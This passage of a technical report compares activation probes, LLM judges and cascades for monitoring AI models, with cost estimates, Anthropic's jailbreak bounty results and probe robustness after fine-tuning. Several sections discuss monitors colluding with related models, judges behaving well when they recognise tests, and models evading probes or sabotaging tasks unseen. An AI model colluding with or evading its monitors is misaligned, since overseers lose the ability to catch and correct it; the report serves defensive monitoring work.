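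The operator should repeat the comparison with equally harmful actions by an unrelated model and by people, because a judge may tend not to block anyone. Suppose the judge misses 15% of faults in the exercise, whoever is responsible. When its verdict has consequences, it misses 40% of the related model's faults, 20% of the unrelated model's and 20% of people's. The consequences add 25 percentage points to the miss rate for the related model and 5 for the others, which suggests that the judge is protecting the related model. If it instead missed 40% of both models' faults and 20% of people's, it would seem to be protecting AI in general, and replacing it with a judge from another developer might not help.

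A judge that recognises a test could behave well during it and collude afterwards. This problem is growing. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Transcripts of real misbehaviour, mixed into the judge's normal work, are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. A probe on the judge can provide separate evidence if it shows that the judge represents an action as harmful while calling it safe.

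Retraining on missed cases is a reasonable remedy for a blind spot, but a colluding monitor might learn to stop covering for the kind of misbehaviour that exposed it while still covering for others. *Model Organisms of Collusion* tests for this by retraining a colluding monitor on reward hacking alone and then checking its verdicts on four other kinds of misbehaviour. An operator can run the same kind of test by leaving some kinds of misbehaviour out of the retraining data and testing the monitor on them afterwards.

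## Working out what each design costs

A judge's running cost depends mostly on its size and how much text it reads. A probe needs so little computation that its costs are mainly for engineering, labels and the people who handle its alarms.

### Operations per token

When a language model processes a token, it multiplies each of its weights by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a judge with $N$ parameters (individual weights) needs about

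$$C_{\text{judge}} \approx 2N$$

operations per token. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, $N$ counts only those. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts.

A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads. If it reads $L$ layers with $d$ activations each, it needs about

$$C_{\text{probe}} \approx 2Ld.$$

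Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, comparing a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter judge. By their figures, the larger model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so the probe needs $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. The judge needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

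The judge's size is about right. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3.2 billion weights in the small model's layers and 0.7 billion in the table that converts tokens to and from numbers. But the larger model's dimensions are wrong. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints its full structure, which has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer. The older Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, which may explain the mistake. The corrected figure for the probe is

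$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 \approx 667{,}000,$$

and the judge needs about 12,000 times as many operations.

The correction nearly halves the ratio but hardly affects the choice between the probe and the judge. The monitored model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The probe adds roughly 0.001% to that, and the judge adds 15%.

Real systems can differ from these estimates by a factor of a few. An earlier Anthropic system, with one classifier for requests and another for replies, added 23% to the computation. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced their version of that pair with a single judge that read whole exchanges, monitoring took 50% more computation. An updated judge, with more efficient serving software, later needed a third as much.

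### Why published savings differ so much

The table shows how many times more computation a judge needs than a probe in several published comparisons.

| Source | Probe | Judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, corrected | Linear, all 62 layers | 4 billion parameters | 12,000 |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attention probes with a small neural network | Gemini models | Over 10,000 |
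| Guan and colleagues | Linear, one layer | 4 billion parameters | 760,000 |
| Guan and colleagues | Linear, one layer | 7 billion parameters | 1.5 million |

The number of layers explains most of the gap between the first and third rows, since the two judges are the same size. Guan and colleagues' probe reads one layer of Qwen2.5-32B and needs about 10,000 operations per token. Some probes do more than take a single weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues, for example, first pass the activations through a small neural network. With 5,376 activations as input, a network layer with 100 outputs takes about 1.1 million operations, a hundred times as many as a linear probe on the same activations.

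The ratio grows in proportion to the judge's size. A judge with one billion parameters would need only about 3,000 times as many operations as the all-layer probe. Some comparisons also leave out part of the judge's computation. Kramár and colleagues did not count the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes before its verdict, so their estimate for that judge is too low.

All these savings apply only if the monitored model has already computed the activations. If the operator has to run the text through Qwen2.5-32B again to obtain them, Guan and colleagues' probe needs about eight times as much computation as the 4-billion-parameter judge.

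The ratios also assume that the judge processes each token once. A judge that checks an agent after every step can do this only with prompt caching, in which the server keeps its intermediate results for text it has already read. Without caching, the judge rereads the transcript at every check. If the agent takes $k$ steps of $t$ tokens each, the judge reads

$$t(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = \frac{t\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

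tokens in total. For 100 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 10.1 million tokens instead of 200,000, which makes the judge about 50 times as expensive.

### What the arithmetic leaves out for a probe

Serving software normally discards each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. In Gemma 3 27B, one token's activations across all 62 layers take up 667 kilobytes at two bytes per value, so a 1,000-token reply produces 667 megabytes. Sending that much data to another machine for every reply would be slow and expensive, so the operator has to build the probe into the software that runs the model and maintain it there.

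Building the infrastructure for probes and classifiers takes skilled staff. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people with work on theirs. Efficiency also influenced their probe's design. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, but in use it keeps a moving average, because that requires storing only one number per conversation.

Training can take a lot of computing resources when the examples are long. The 22-fold increase that Kramár and colleagues reported for long prompts came from moving data in and out of memory. They normally load all the training activations into the memory of their accelerators (chips built for AI) and go through them 1,000 times. At Gemma 3 27B's width, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt fill about 11 gigabytes. A large collection of such prompts doesn't fit, so the software has to keep swapping data.

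An operator can also save compute by training each probe from fewer random starting points. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. Switching from the simplest probe design to the best one lowered it by 3.9 points.

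Any trained monitor needs labelled data, which is expensive in specialised fields. Kramár and colleagues needed cybersecurity experts for some of their labels. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe needed only about a quarter of their training data. A prompted judge needs far fewer labels than a trained monitor.

Each monitored model also needs its own probe. A company with five models and four kinds of harm to detect would need 20 single-purpose probes, but one judge with four sets of instructions could cover everything. Building a new probe takes little computation if the old labelled text is still suitable. Running 20,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each through a 27-billion-parameter model takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or six hours on one accelerator that averages 100 trillion operations per second. Testing the new probe is likely to take much longer.

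### What a judge costs beyond its operations

A judge is a second model to deploy, with its own hardware, updates and spare capacity for busy hours. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter model's weights take up 8 gigabytes of memory, and caching a 32,768-token conversation adds 4.7 gigabytes. With 20 such conversations open at once, the caches would take up almost 12 times as much memory as the weights.

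A judge can also delay the reply. If it has to approve a request before the model starts to answer, the judge and the model can read the request at the same time, and a small judge will often finish first. But if the judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, at 100 tokens per second, the customer waits about two seconds longer. A probe produces its score almost as soon as the model has read the request.

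A longer transcript has more tokens and also takes more operations per token, because the comparisons with earlier text are no longer negligible. In a layer that compares each token with all the earlier text, these comparisons take about $2na$ operations per token, averaged over a transcript of $n$ tokens, where $a$ is the total size of the lists of numbers that the layer compares. In Gemma 3 27B, $a$ is 4,096, and only 10 of the 62 layers cover all the earlier text. The rest cover at most 1,024 tokens. For a 100,000-token transcript, the comparisons in those 10 layers add about 8 billion operations per token, or 15%. If all 62 layers covered all the earlier text, the number of operations per token would nearly double. A linear probe needs the same number of operations per token however long the transcript is.

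### METR's $400,000 bill

METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in API credits, which it received free, to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, examining even 20,000 of the agents that OpenAI had launched would cost about $6 million.

A monitor that reads each transcript once would be far cheaper. Many of the 1,300 transcripts contained millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, the total was 6.5 billion, and reading them all once at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens would cost $13,000, about 3% of METR's bill. METR probably spent most of the money on repeated reading and on the text that its AI agents wrote, because its investigation was open-ended and the agents often managed many other agents and searched for patterns.

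Speed was a constraint too. OpenAI raised METR's rate limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 180 million and then 400 million. At the final limit, reading 6.5 billion tokens once takes about 16 minutes. A person reading 250 words per minute would need more than 160 years of full-time work to read the same text.

The credits didn't cover the remaining human work. The AI agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

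### A monthly budget for one service

Suppose a company runs Gemma 3 27B on rented hardware. It could monitor the model with an all-layer probe, a separate judge with 4 billion parameters, or the same 27-billion-parameter model in a fresh context. The prices and staff time below are illustrative assumptions:

- The service handles one million exchanges a day, each 2,000 tokens long including the reply. That is 60 billion tokens in a 30-day month.
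- An accelerator costs $3 an hour and averages 100 trillion operations per second, allowing for idle time.
- Each judge reads every token once and answers with a single score.
- An engineer costs $16,000 a month. The probe takes half of one engineer's time, and either judge takes a quarter.
- Labels cost $1.20 each and last a year. The probe and the small judge each need 20,000, and the large judge, which the company only prompts, needs 2,000.
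- Every design flags 0.05% of exchanges, which was the rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system on real traffic.
- A person reviews every flag. Each review takes three minutes, and reviewers cost $40 an hour.

| Monthly cost | Probe | 4-billion-parameter judge | Same model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | $0.33 | $4,000 | $27,000 |
| Engineering | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Labels | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
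| Human review | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $40,000 | $61,200 |

The probe and the small judge cost the same here only because the judge's computation happens to cost as much as the probe's extra engineering. With ten times the traffic, computation would cost $40,000 a month for the judge and about $3 for the probe, while engineering costs might hardly change. For a small service, the judge could easily be cheaper.

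Running the monitored model also costs $27,000 by this method, so using it as its own judge doubles the computing bill. Kramár and colleagues give the same warning about any judge of comparable ability. The true increase may be smaller, because a judge mostly reads, and models use hardware more efficiently when reading than when writing. The probe would lose its advantage if the company couldn't capture activations from the live model, because the company would then have to run all the text through a second copy for another $27,000.

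A cascade that sends 5.5% of exchanges to the small judge, the share in Cunningham and colleagues' final system, would reduce that judge's computing cost to about $220. The company would still have to maintain both monitors.

Human review costs more than computation in all three designs, so the false positive rate can matter more than the choice of model. If the probe flagged 0.1% of exchanges instead of 0.05%, review would cost an extra $30,000, more than the large judge's computing bill. At 0.38%, the rate of Anthropic's earlier system, review would cost $228,000. A company that automatically blocks flagged exchanges avoids this expense, but false alarms then block its customers' harmless exchanges.

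The budget also changes if the same 60 billion tokens come from agents. Suppose the service runs 10,000 sessions a day, each with 100 steps of 2,000 tokens, and the small judge checks every step. With perfect caching, the judge's computation still costs about $4,000 a month, plus extra for looking back over long transcripts. Without caching, it costs about $200,000 a month.

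## Combining a probe with a judge

A probe is cheap enough to check every token, and a judge can often do better on the cases that the probe finds doubtful, so it makes sense to use both. There are three main kinds of hybrid:

- **Cascade.** The probe reads all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the judge.
- **Ensemble.** The probe and the judge both score every exchange, and a formula merges their scores.
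- **Partly shared network.** The monitor runs on most of the monitored model's layers and adds or retrains a small part of its own.

### What a cascade costs and catches

If the probe costs $c_1$ per exchange, the judge costs $c_2$, and the probe escalates a share $e$ of all exchanges, the average cost per exchange is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Because $c_1$ is close to zero for a probe, the total cost is roughly proportional to $e$. Escalating 10% of traffic instead of 5% roughly doubles the cost.

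If the cascade acts only when the judge confirms the probe's suspicion, it detects a share

$$r = r_1 r_2$$

of harmful exchanges. Here $r_1$ is the share of them that the probe escalates, and $r_2$ is the share of those escalated exchanges that the judge flags. With $r_1 = 0.98$ and $r_2 = 0.95$, the cascade catches $0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.93$, or 93%. The judge never sees the 2% that the probe missed, so even a perfect judge would raise detection only to 98%.

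The false alarm rates also multiply, which is the main advantage of a cascade. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the judge flags 1% of those, the cascade flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

An attacker can beat this kind of cascade by fooling either monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that if an attacker can get the first monitor to classify a harmful prompt as harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger one. The operator can make this harder by setting the probe's threshold low, but improving the judge doesn't help with attacks that still score below the threshold.

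Different blind spots are also a slight disadvantage when both monitors have to agree, although they are an advantage when either can stop an exchange by itself. Suppose the probe misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the judge would miss 5% if it read them all. The cascade catches 95% if the judge's misses include all of the probe's, but 93% if the two have no misses in common.

### Checking a random sample of the rest

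The operator can also send the judge a random share $s$ of the exchanges that the probe did not escalate. If the judge is as good on these as on the others, detection becomes

$$r = r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)\,s\,r_2.$$

With the same numbers, a 1% sample raises detection only from 93.10% to 93.12%, so it does almost nothing to stop individual attacks.

It is more useful against someone who finds a reliable way past the probe and keeps using it. The chance that the judge catches at least one of $n$ such attempts is $1-(1-s\,r_2)^n$, which is 62% after 100 attempts and 94% after 300. By then the attacker may have got what they wanted, but the operator at least learns that the probe can be evaded.

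Random sampling is a poor way to measure how often the probe misses rare harms. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day, ten of them harmful, and the probe misses one harmful exchange every five days on average. A 1% random sample would give the judge one of these missed exchanges about every 500 days. If the judge also flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges it reads, reviewers would see about 5,000 false alarms from the sample in that time. Testers who deliberately attack the system can find its weaknesses much faster. The operator could also sample more heavily from exchanges that scored just below the threshold, but should keep some of the sample random because an effective attack may score very low.

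### Merging the scores

In an ensemble, the judge reads every exchange, including those a cascade's probe would not pass on, but this takes more compute than a cascade. The simplest rule is to act if either monitor flags an exchange. An attacker then has to fool both, but customers are also exposed to false alarms from both, so each monitor needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

The other common rule averages the scores:

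$$z = \alpha z_{\text{probe}} + (1-\alpha) z_{\text{judge}}.$$

The scores are logits, which are negative when a monitor's estimated probability of harm is below 50% and positive when it is above 50%. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0, and an exchange scores −1 on the probe and +3 on the judge. The average is +1, so the ensemble flags the exchange. A cascade that escalates only exchanges with positive probe scores would not flag it.

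The probe's and judge's scores must be on comparable scales before they can be averaged. A judge that gives a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't produce logits, so the operator has to convert its ratings using labelled examples.

### Anthropic's four systems

The most thorough public test of a hybrid is the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who compared four systems for stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

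- **Last generation.** One classifier read requests and another read replies without seeing the request.
- **Exchange classifier.** A single judge, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, read each reply together with the request.
- **Two-stage cascade.** A small language model screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a judge fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was about three times as large.
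- **Production system.** A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened all traffic and escalated about 5.5% of it to a judge fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The production system is both a cascade and an ensemble. For escalated exchanges, the final score is $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{judge}}$. If the probe gives an exchange +4 and the judge gives it −3, the final score is +0.85, so fooling the judge isn't necessarily enough. Exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate never reach the judge.

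Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 for attacks that worked across eight target questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
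|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and no attack got harmful answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme got harmful answers to all eight from the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone could therefore still find such an attack on the production system.

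In the two-stage cascade, the screening model costs a third as much as the judge, and the judge reviews 10% of exchanges, so the cost per exchange is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times that of running the judge on everything. A probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of exchanges to the judge, which brings the figure down to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the cascade's cost, which matches the reduction the researchers reported.

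In an experiment on recorded attacks, a similar cascade outperformed the judge alone with a hundredth of the computation, which implies that it escalated only about 1% of exchanges. The probe in the production system escalates 5.5%, so that system uses about one-eighteenth of the computation needed to run the judge on all traffic.

### What muddies the comparison

The four systems differ in more than their design:

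- **The monitored model.** The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that refuses more often by itself makes any monitor look better. The researchers argue that the classifiers matter most, so this should have little effect on their comparison of the two oldest systems.
- **The judge.** Both cascades used the newer judge, which needs only a third of the computation, so part of their saving has nothing to do with cascades or probes.
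- **The questions.** Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the criteria for grading them.
- **The rewards.** Anthropic also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for narrower ones.

The number of vulnerabilities is also too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the production system had the same vulnerability rate as the two-stage cascade, testers would find one or none in 198,000 independent attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the last-generation system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. There is strong evidence that the production system uses much less compute, but only weak evidence that it is more robust than the two-stage cascade.

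The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. The paper compares the production system's rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system. But Anthropic's own version of that earlier system had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the production system.

The judge and the monitored model come from the same developer, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they share a base model. The researchers also trained an earlier version of the probe, which read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, on scores from a classifier fine-tuned from that same model. The hybrid still worked well against misuse, but no system in the comparison had a judge from another developer, so the test can't show whether one would have done better.

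Adding components also creates new ways for the system to fail. The researchers found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as well as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The cascade passes exchanges below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to a judge. If a share $h$ of harmful exchanges scores above the upper threshold and a share $g$ falls in between, detection is

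$$r = h + g\,r_2.$$

Suppose the probe again misses 2% of harmful exchanges but flags 60% confidently enough to skip the judge. The judge reviews the other 38% and catches 95% of them. The cascade then detects $0.60 + 0.38 \times 0.95 = 96\%$, compared with 93% when the judge has to confirm every flag. But if the probe confidently flags a harmless exchange, the judge can't correct the error.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. A safer conclusion is that the cascade matched Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. It's unclear how many exchanges went to the judge, because the paper gives 8%, less than 10% and about 3% in different places,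 while a fiftieth of the cost implies about 2%.

Beyond a certain point, sending more exchanges to the judge raised the error, because Flash overturned some of the probe's correct verdicts. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

Combining the probe and the judge in this cascade seemed to help even though they used the same weights. A hybrid can evidently benefit from using one model in two ways, as well as from using two models.

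Adaptive attacks are again the weakness. The judge would receive some of the rewritten attacks that the probe alone misses, but any that score below the lower threshold get through without review.

McKenzie and colleagues tried a different rule for deciding what to escalate. They ranked all exchanges by probe score and sent the judge those closest to the middle of the ranking. They averaged the probe's and judge's scores for those exchanges and used the probe's score alone for the rest.

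The smallest judge, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, had a lower AUROC than the probe, but the two together did better than either alone. The judge must therefore have been right about some cases that the probe got wrong. The probe ran on Llama-3.3-70B, so this pair also combined models from two developers, although a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked well as the judge too.

The benefit shrank as the judge got better. A cascade that used the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of exchanges was as accurate as using that judge on all of them. With the strongest judge, Llama-3.3-70B itself, the cascade never beat the judge alone, and its only advantage was that it used less compute.

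An operator shouldn't copy the escalation rule unchanged. Half of the conversations in the test were high-stakes, so the probe was least certain about those in the middle of its ranking. On a real service, almost all conversations are harmless, so the middle of the ranking is ordinary traffic. The judge should instead get the conversations near the probe's decision threshold.

### Layers against misbehaviour by the model

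The Anthropic and Google systems both guard against users. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither paper deals with misaligned models, such as a model that learns during training to evade its probe.

OpenAI uses layers for that threat. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes the system that watches its models inside the company:

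- **Layer 0:** activation probes.
- **Layer 1:** a model-based reviewer.
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent.
- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation.

People then respond to what the system finds. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal cases the ordinary layers missed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents monitoring as one defence alongside alignment training, isolated test environments and safeguards that block harmful outputs.

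When the threat is the model itself, the order of the layers affects how independent the whole system is. Suppose an operator guards against collusion by using a judge from another developer, but the judge reads only the exchanges that a probe escalates. If the monitored model's activations look normal while it sabotages a task, the probe escalates nothing and the judge never sees the sabotage. To benefit from an unrelated judge, the operator has to show it some exchanges that the probe did not choose. These could be a random sample, or every action above a certain level of risk, such as changes to the monitoring code.

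### Retraining only the last layer

A monitor that shares part of the model's network can do more computation than a probe without running a whole second model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the final layer of a large Claude model and retrained the copy to classify prompts. The earlier layers process the conversation once, and their output goes to both the original final layer, which produces the reply, and the retrained copy, which produces the classification. Because the original layer is unchanged, the monitor can't affect the quality of the replies.

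The researchers trained the monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. They tested it on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that testers had written to attack a different system. They measured performance with a version of AUROC that emphasizes false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Monitor | Added computation, relative to the monitored model | Separate classifier with similar performance |
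|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1% | One that adds somewhat over 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | One that adds 25% |

The compute figures in the middle column are illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the model's real dimensions. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of only the last one brought no clear improvement, apparently because the earlier layers already computed most of the information the classifier uses.

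On examples like the training data, the retrained layer's errors resembled those of much smaller classifiers, but it did far better than they did on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers think it generalises better because it builds on a larger model. A developer who compared the monitors only on held-out training data could have rejected the better one.

Both monitors also worked as the first stage of a cascade, with a fully retrained copy of the large model as the judge. This cut the compute needed more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the judge alone, probably because the first stage removed more of the judge's false alarms than of its correct detections.

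None of the testers' attacks targeted these monitors, so the results don't show how well a retrained layer works against someone trying to fool it. Like a probe, a retrained layer can use only what the earlier layers represent.

An adapter is a more flexible way to share a model. It is a small set of trained weights that the operator adds to existing layers and switches on only for monitoring. Oldfield, Im and colleagues used monitors of this kind to compare original and replayed computations. An adapter can change how the model processes the text, not just how the monitor reads the result, but it takes more compute to run. If it changes the second half of the layers, the model has to repeat that half of its computation for every token the monitor reads.

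### Asking the model before reading the probe

In prompted probing, the operator adds a question to the text, such as whether it contains a harmful request, and the probe reads the activations that follow. The question causes the model to concentrate the relevant evidence in those activations, and the probe learns from labelled examples how to interpret them.

Tillman and Mossing call their version a simpler form of a 2023 technique for finding such patterns without labels. They also cite deception research in which probes on a follow-up question often detected lies better than text-only methods.

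Adding the question takes more computation because the monitored model has to process the extra tokens. In Anthropic's test, a probe with a question performed about as well as the moving-average probe without one, but added 3% to the computation instead of 0.1%. The extra computation therefore wasn't worthwhile there, though it might be for harms that the model doesn't evaluate unless prompted.

The test covered only users' prompts. If the operator asks about the model's own actions in the same conversation, self-attribution bias could affect the activations as well as the answer. Labelled examples of the model's own recent actions would show whether the probe can correct for this.

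### Borrowing the module that drafts tokens

Many newer models come with a small extra module that makes them faster through speculative decoding. The module predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns this module into a monitor.

The module normally combines the main model's activations with the next token. For monitoring, the researchers replace the token with a learned list of numbers. The module compares this input with everything earlier in the conversation, and a linear classifier classifies the result. The researchers train the learned inputs and the classifier, usually about 16,000 to 20,000 numbers, and leave the model and the module unchanged.

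This adds little computation, because the module has already processed the conversation and keeps its intermediate results in memory. An operator can run several monitors on one module, each with its own learned inputs, for less than 1% extra computation per monitor. Monitoring stays separate from drafting, so it doesn't make the module's guesses worse.

The researchers tested how well the method detected harmful prompts in several languages, using a set that was half safe and half unsafe. On Qwen3.5-27B, its accuracy was between 76.2% and 78.2%, depending on how many learned inputs it used. A more conventional probe, based on one of Kramár and colleagues' designs, reached 77.8%. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to act as a judge, reached 78.1%, compared with 74.5% for Qwen3Guard and 67.3% for Llama Guard 3.

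With only 500 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, so the two kinds of probe and GPT-5.4-mini are effectively tied. The probes were also trained on 10,000 examples from the same collection, while the judges were not. In a more informative test on a different collection of prompts, the conventional probe on Qwen3.5-9B fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while the probe that used the drafting module rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.0%.

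An accuracy of 78% on an evenly balanced test is far too low for blocking customers' requests, and the researchers didn't report miss rates at low false positive rates or test adaptive attacks. The method's accuracy also depends on the quality of the drafting module. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose module was trained separately after the main model, accuracy was only about 65%. The conventional probe did little better on that model, at 67%, so the low accuracy may be partly due to the model itself.

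## Keeping a monitor valid when the model changes

An update that improves a model can break its monitor without any visible sign. A developer's further training, like a customer's fine-tuning, can move the features that a probe reads, but the probe keeps producing scores with its old learned numbers $w$.

Updating the monitored model doesn't change a separate judge, but the judge may not be capable enough to assess a stronger model, or may misread an unfamiliar style. In Guan and colleagues' tests, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe replies, Qwen3Guard missed 18.6% of harmful replies from a small reasoning model and flagged 12.4% of safe ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-32B were 3.2% and 5.6%.

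A developer can keep the judge up to date by rebuilding it from each new model. But if the latest training led the model to treat working around a restriction as acceptable, the new judge may do the same. The developer might catch this by running the previous judge alongside the new one for a while and having people read the cases where the two judges disagree.

### From a model to its fine-tuned versions

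In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open-weight models, updated the models in twelve ways and reran the unchanged probes. Some updates only quantized the models, storing their weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned them with LoRA. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
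|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. In 57% of cases, probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with only 8% for probes that separated harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. AUROC also understated the damage. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of those requests caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

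*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much better results after heavier training of the models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to each developer's chat version and to a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

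A little geometry explains why such a rotation can do so little damage. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ widths apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an update rotates the direction by an angle $\theta$ and changes nothing else, the old probe keeps a separation of $d\cos\theta$. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of $d$, which lowers an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better still and kept 88% to 98% of the separation, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that $w$ ignores.

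The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. Duan's most stable probe used the same set, so Tsatsos may have tested one of the easier cases.

Even there, the thresholds did not remain valid. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, an increase that an operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed.

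When a probe does fail, the information it needs has usually survived. Duan found that retraining on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The operator runs the same ordinary texts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ that turns the new activations into the old ones. If $A$ is linear, the operator can fold it into the probe,

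$$w \cdot (A x) + b = (A^{\top} w) \cdot x + b,$$

so the repaired probe costs no more to run. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan's criterion was lenient, since recovering half the loss was enough, but the probes for harmful requests and personal information typically returned to about their original AUROC. The repair works only if the operator has kept the old model.

### To a new release or an unrelated model

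A probe is more likely to still work on a new release if the developer trained that release from the same base model as the previous one, but the kind of training matters too. In a preliminary check by Tsatsos, models trained only by reinforcement learning (in which a model gets a reward for each attempt and learns to earn more) had almost the same activations as their base models. Distillation changed the activations far more.

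The old $w$ has no meaning with a new base model and may not have the right number of entries. Tsatsos cites work by Anthropic in which a direction for detecting deliberately backdoored models carried over between models with the same base, but not to models with other bases.

A learned map between two models' activations can sometimes let a probe trained on one work on the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-70M. A probe trained on the smaller model then worked on the larger one about as well as a probe trained there. Both models are tiny, belong to the same family and were trained on the same data, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated models. The map also discards whatever the smaller model cannot represent, which could include what a more capable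 model understands about a harmful request.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) trains a small network to decide, for each input, which layers of two models correspond. It reports that this helps most when the models differ in family or depth. A good map between activations doesn't guarantee a low miss rate on a safety task. A developer who has kept the labelled text can usually train a new probe, so a map is most useful to someone who has the old probe but not its training data.

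### A repair that did not depend on the old probe surviving

A result from Guan and colleagues looks like strong evidence that probes survive fine-tuning. They gave Qwen2.5-14B safety training, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. The average success rate of two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. Using a probe to trigger blocking cut that rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

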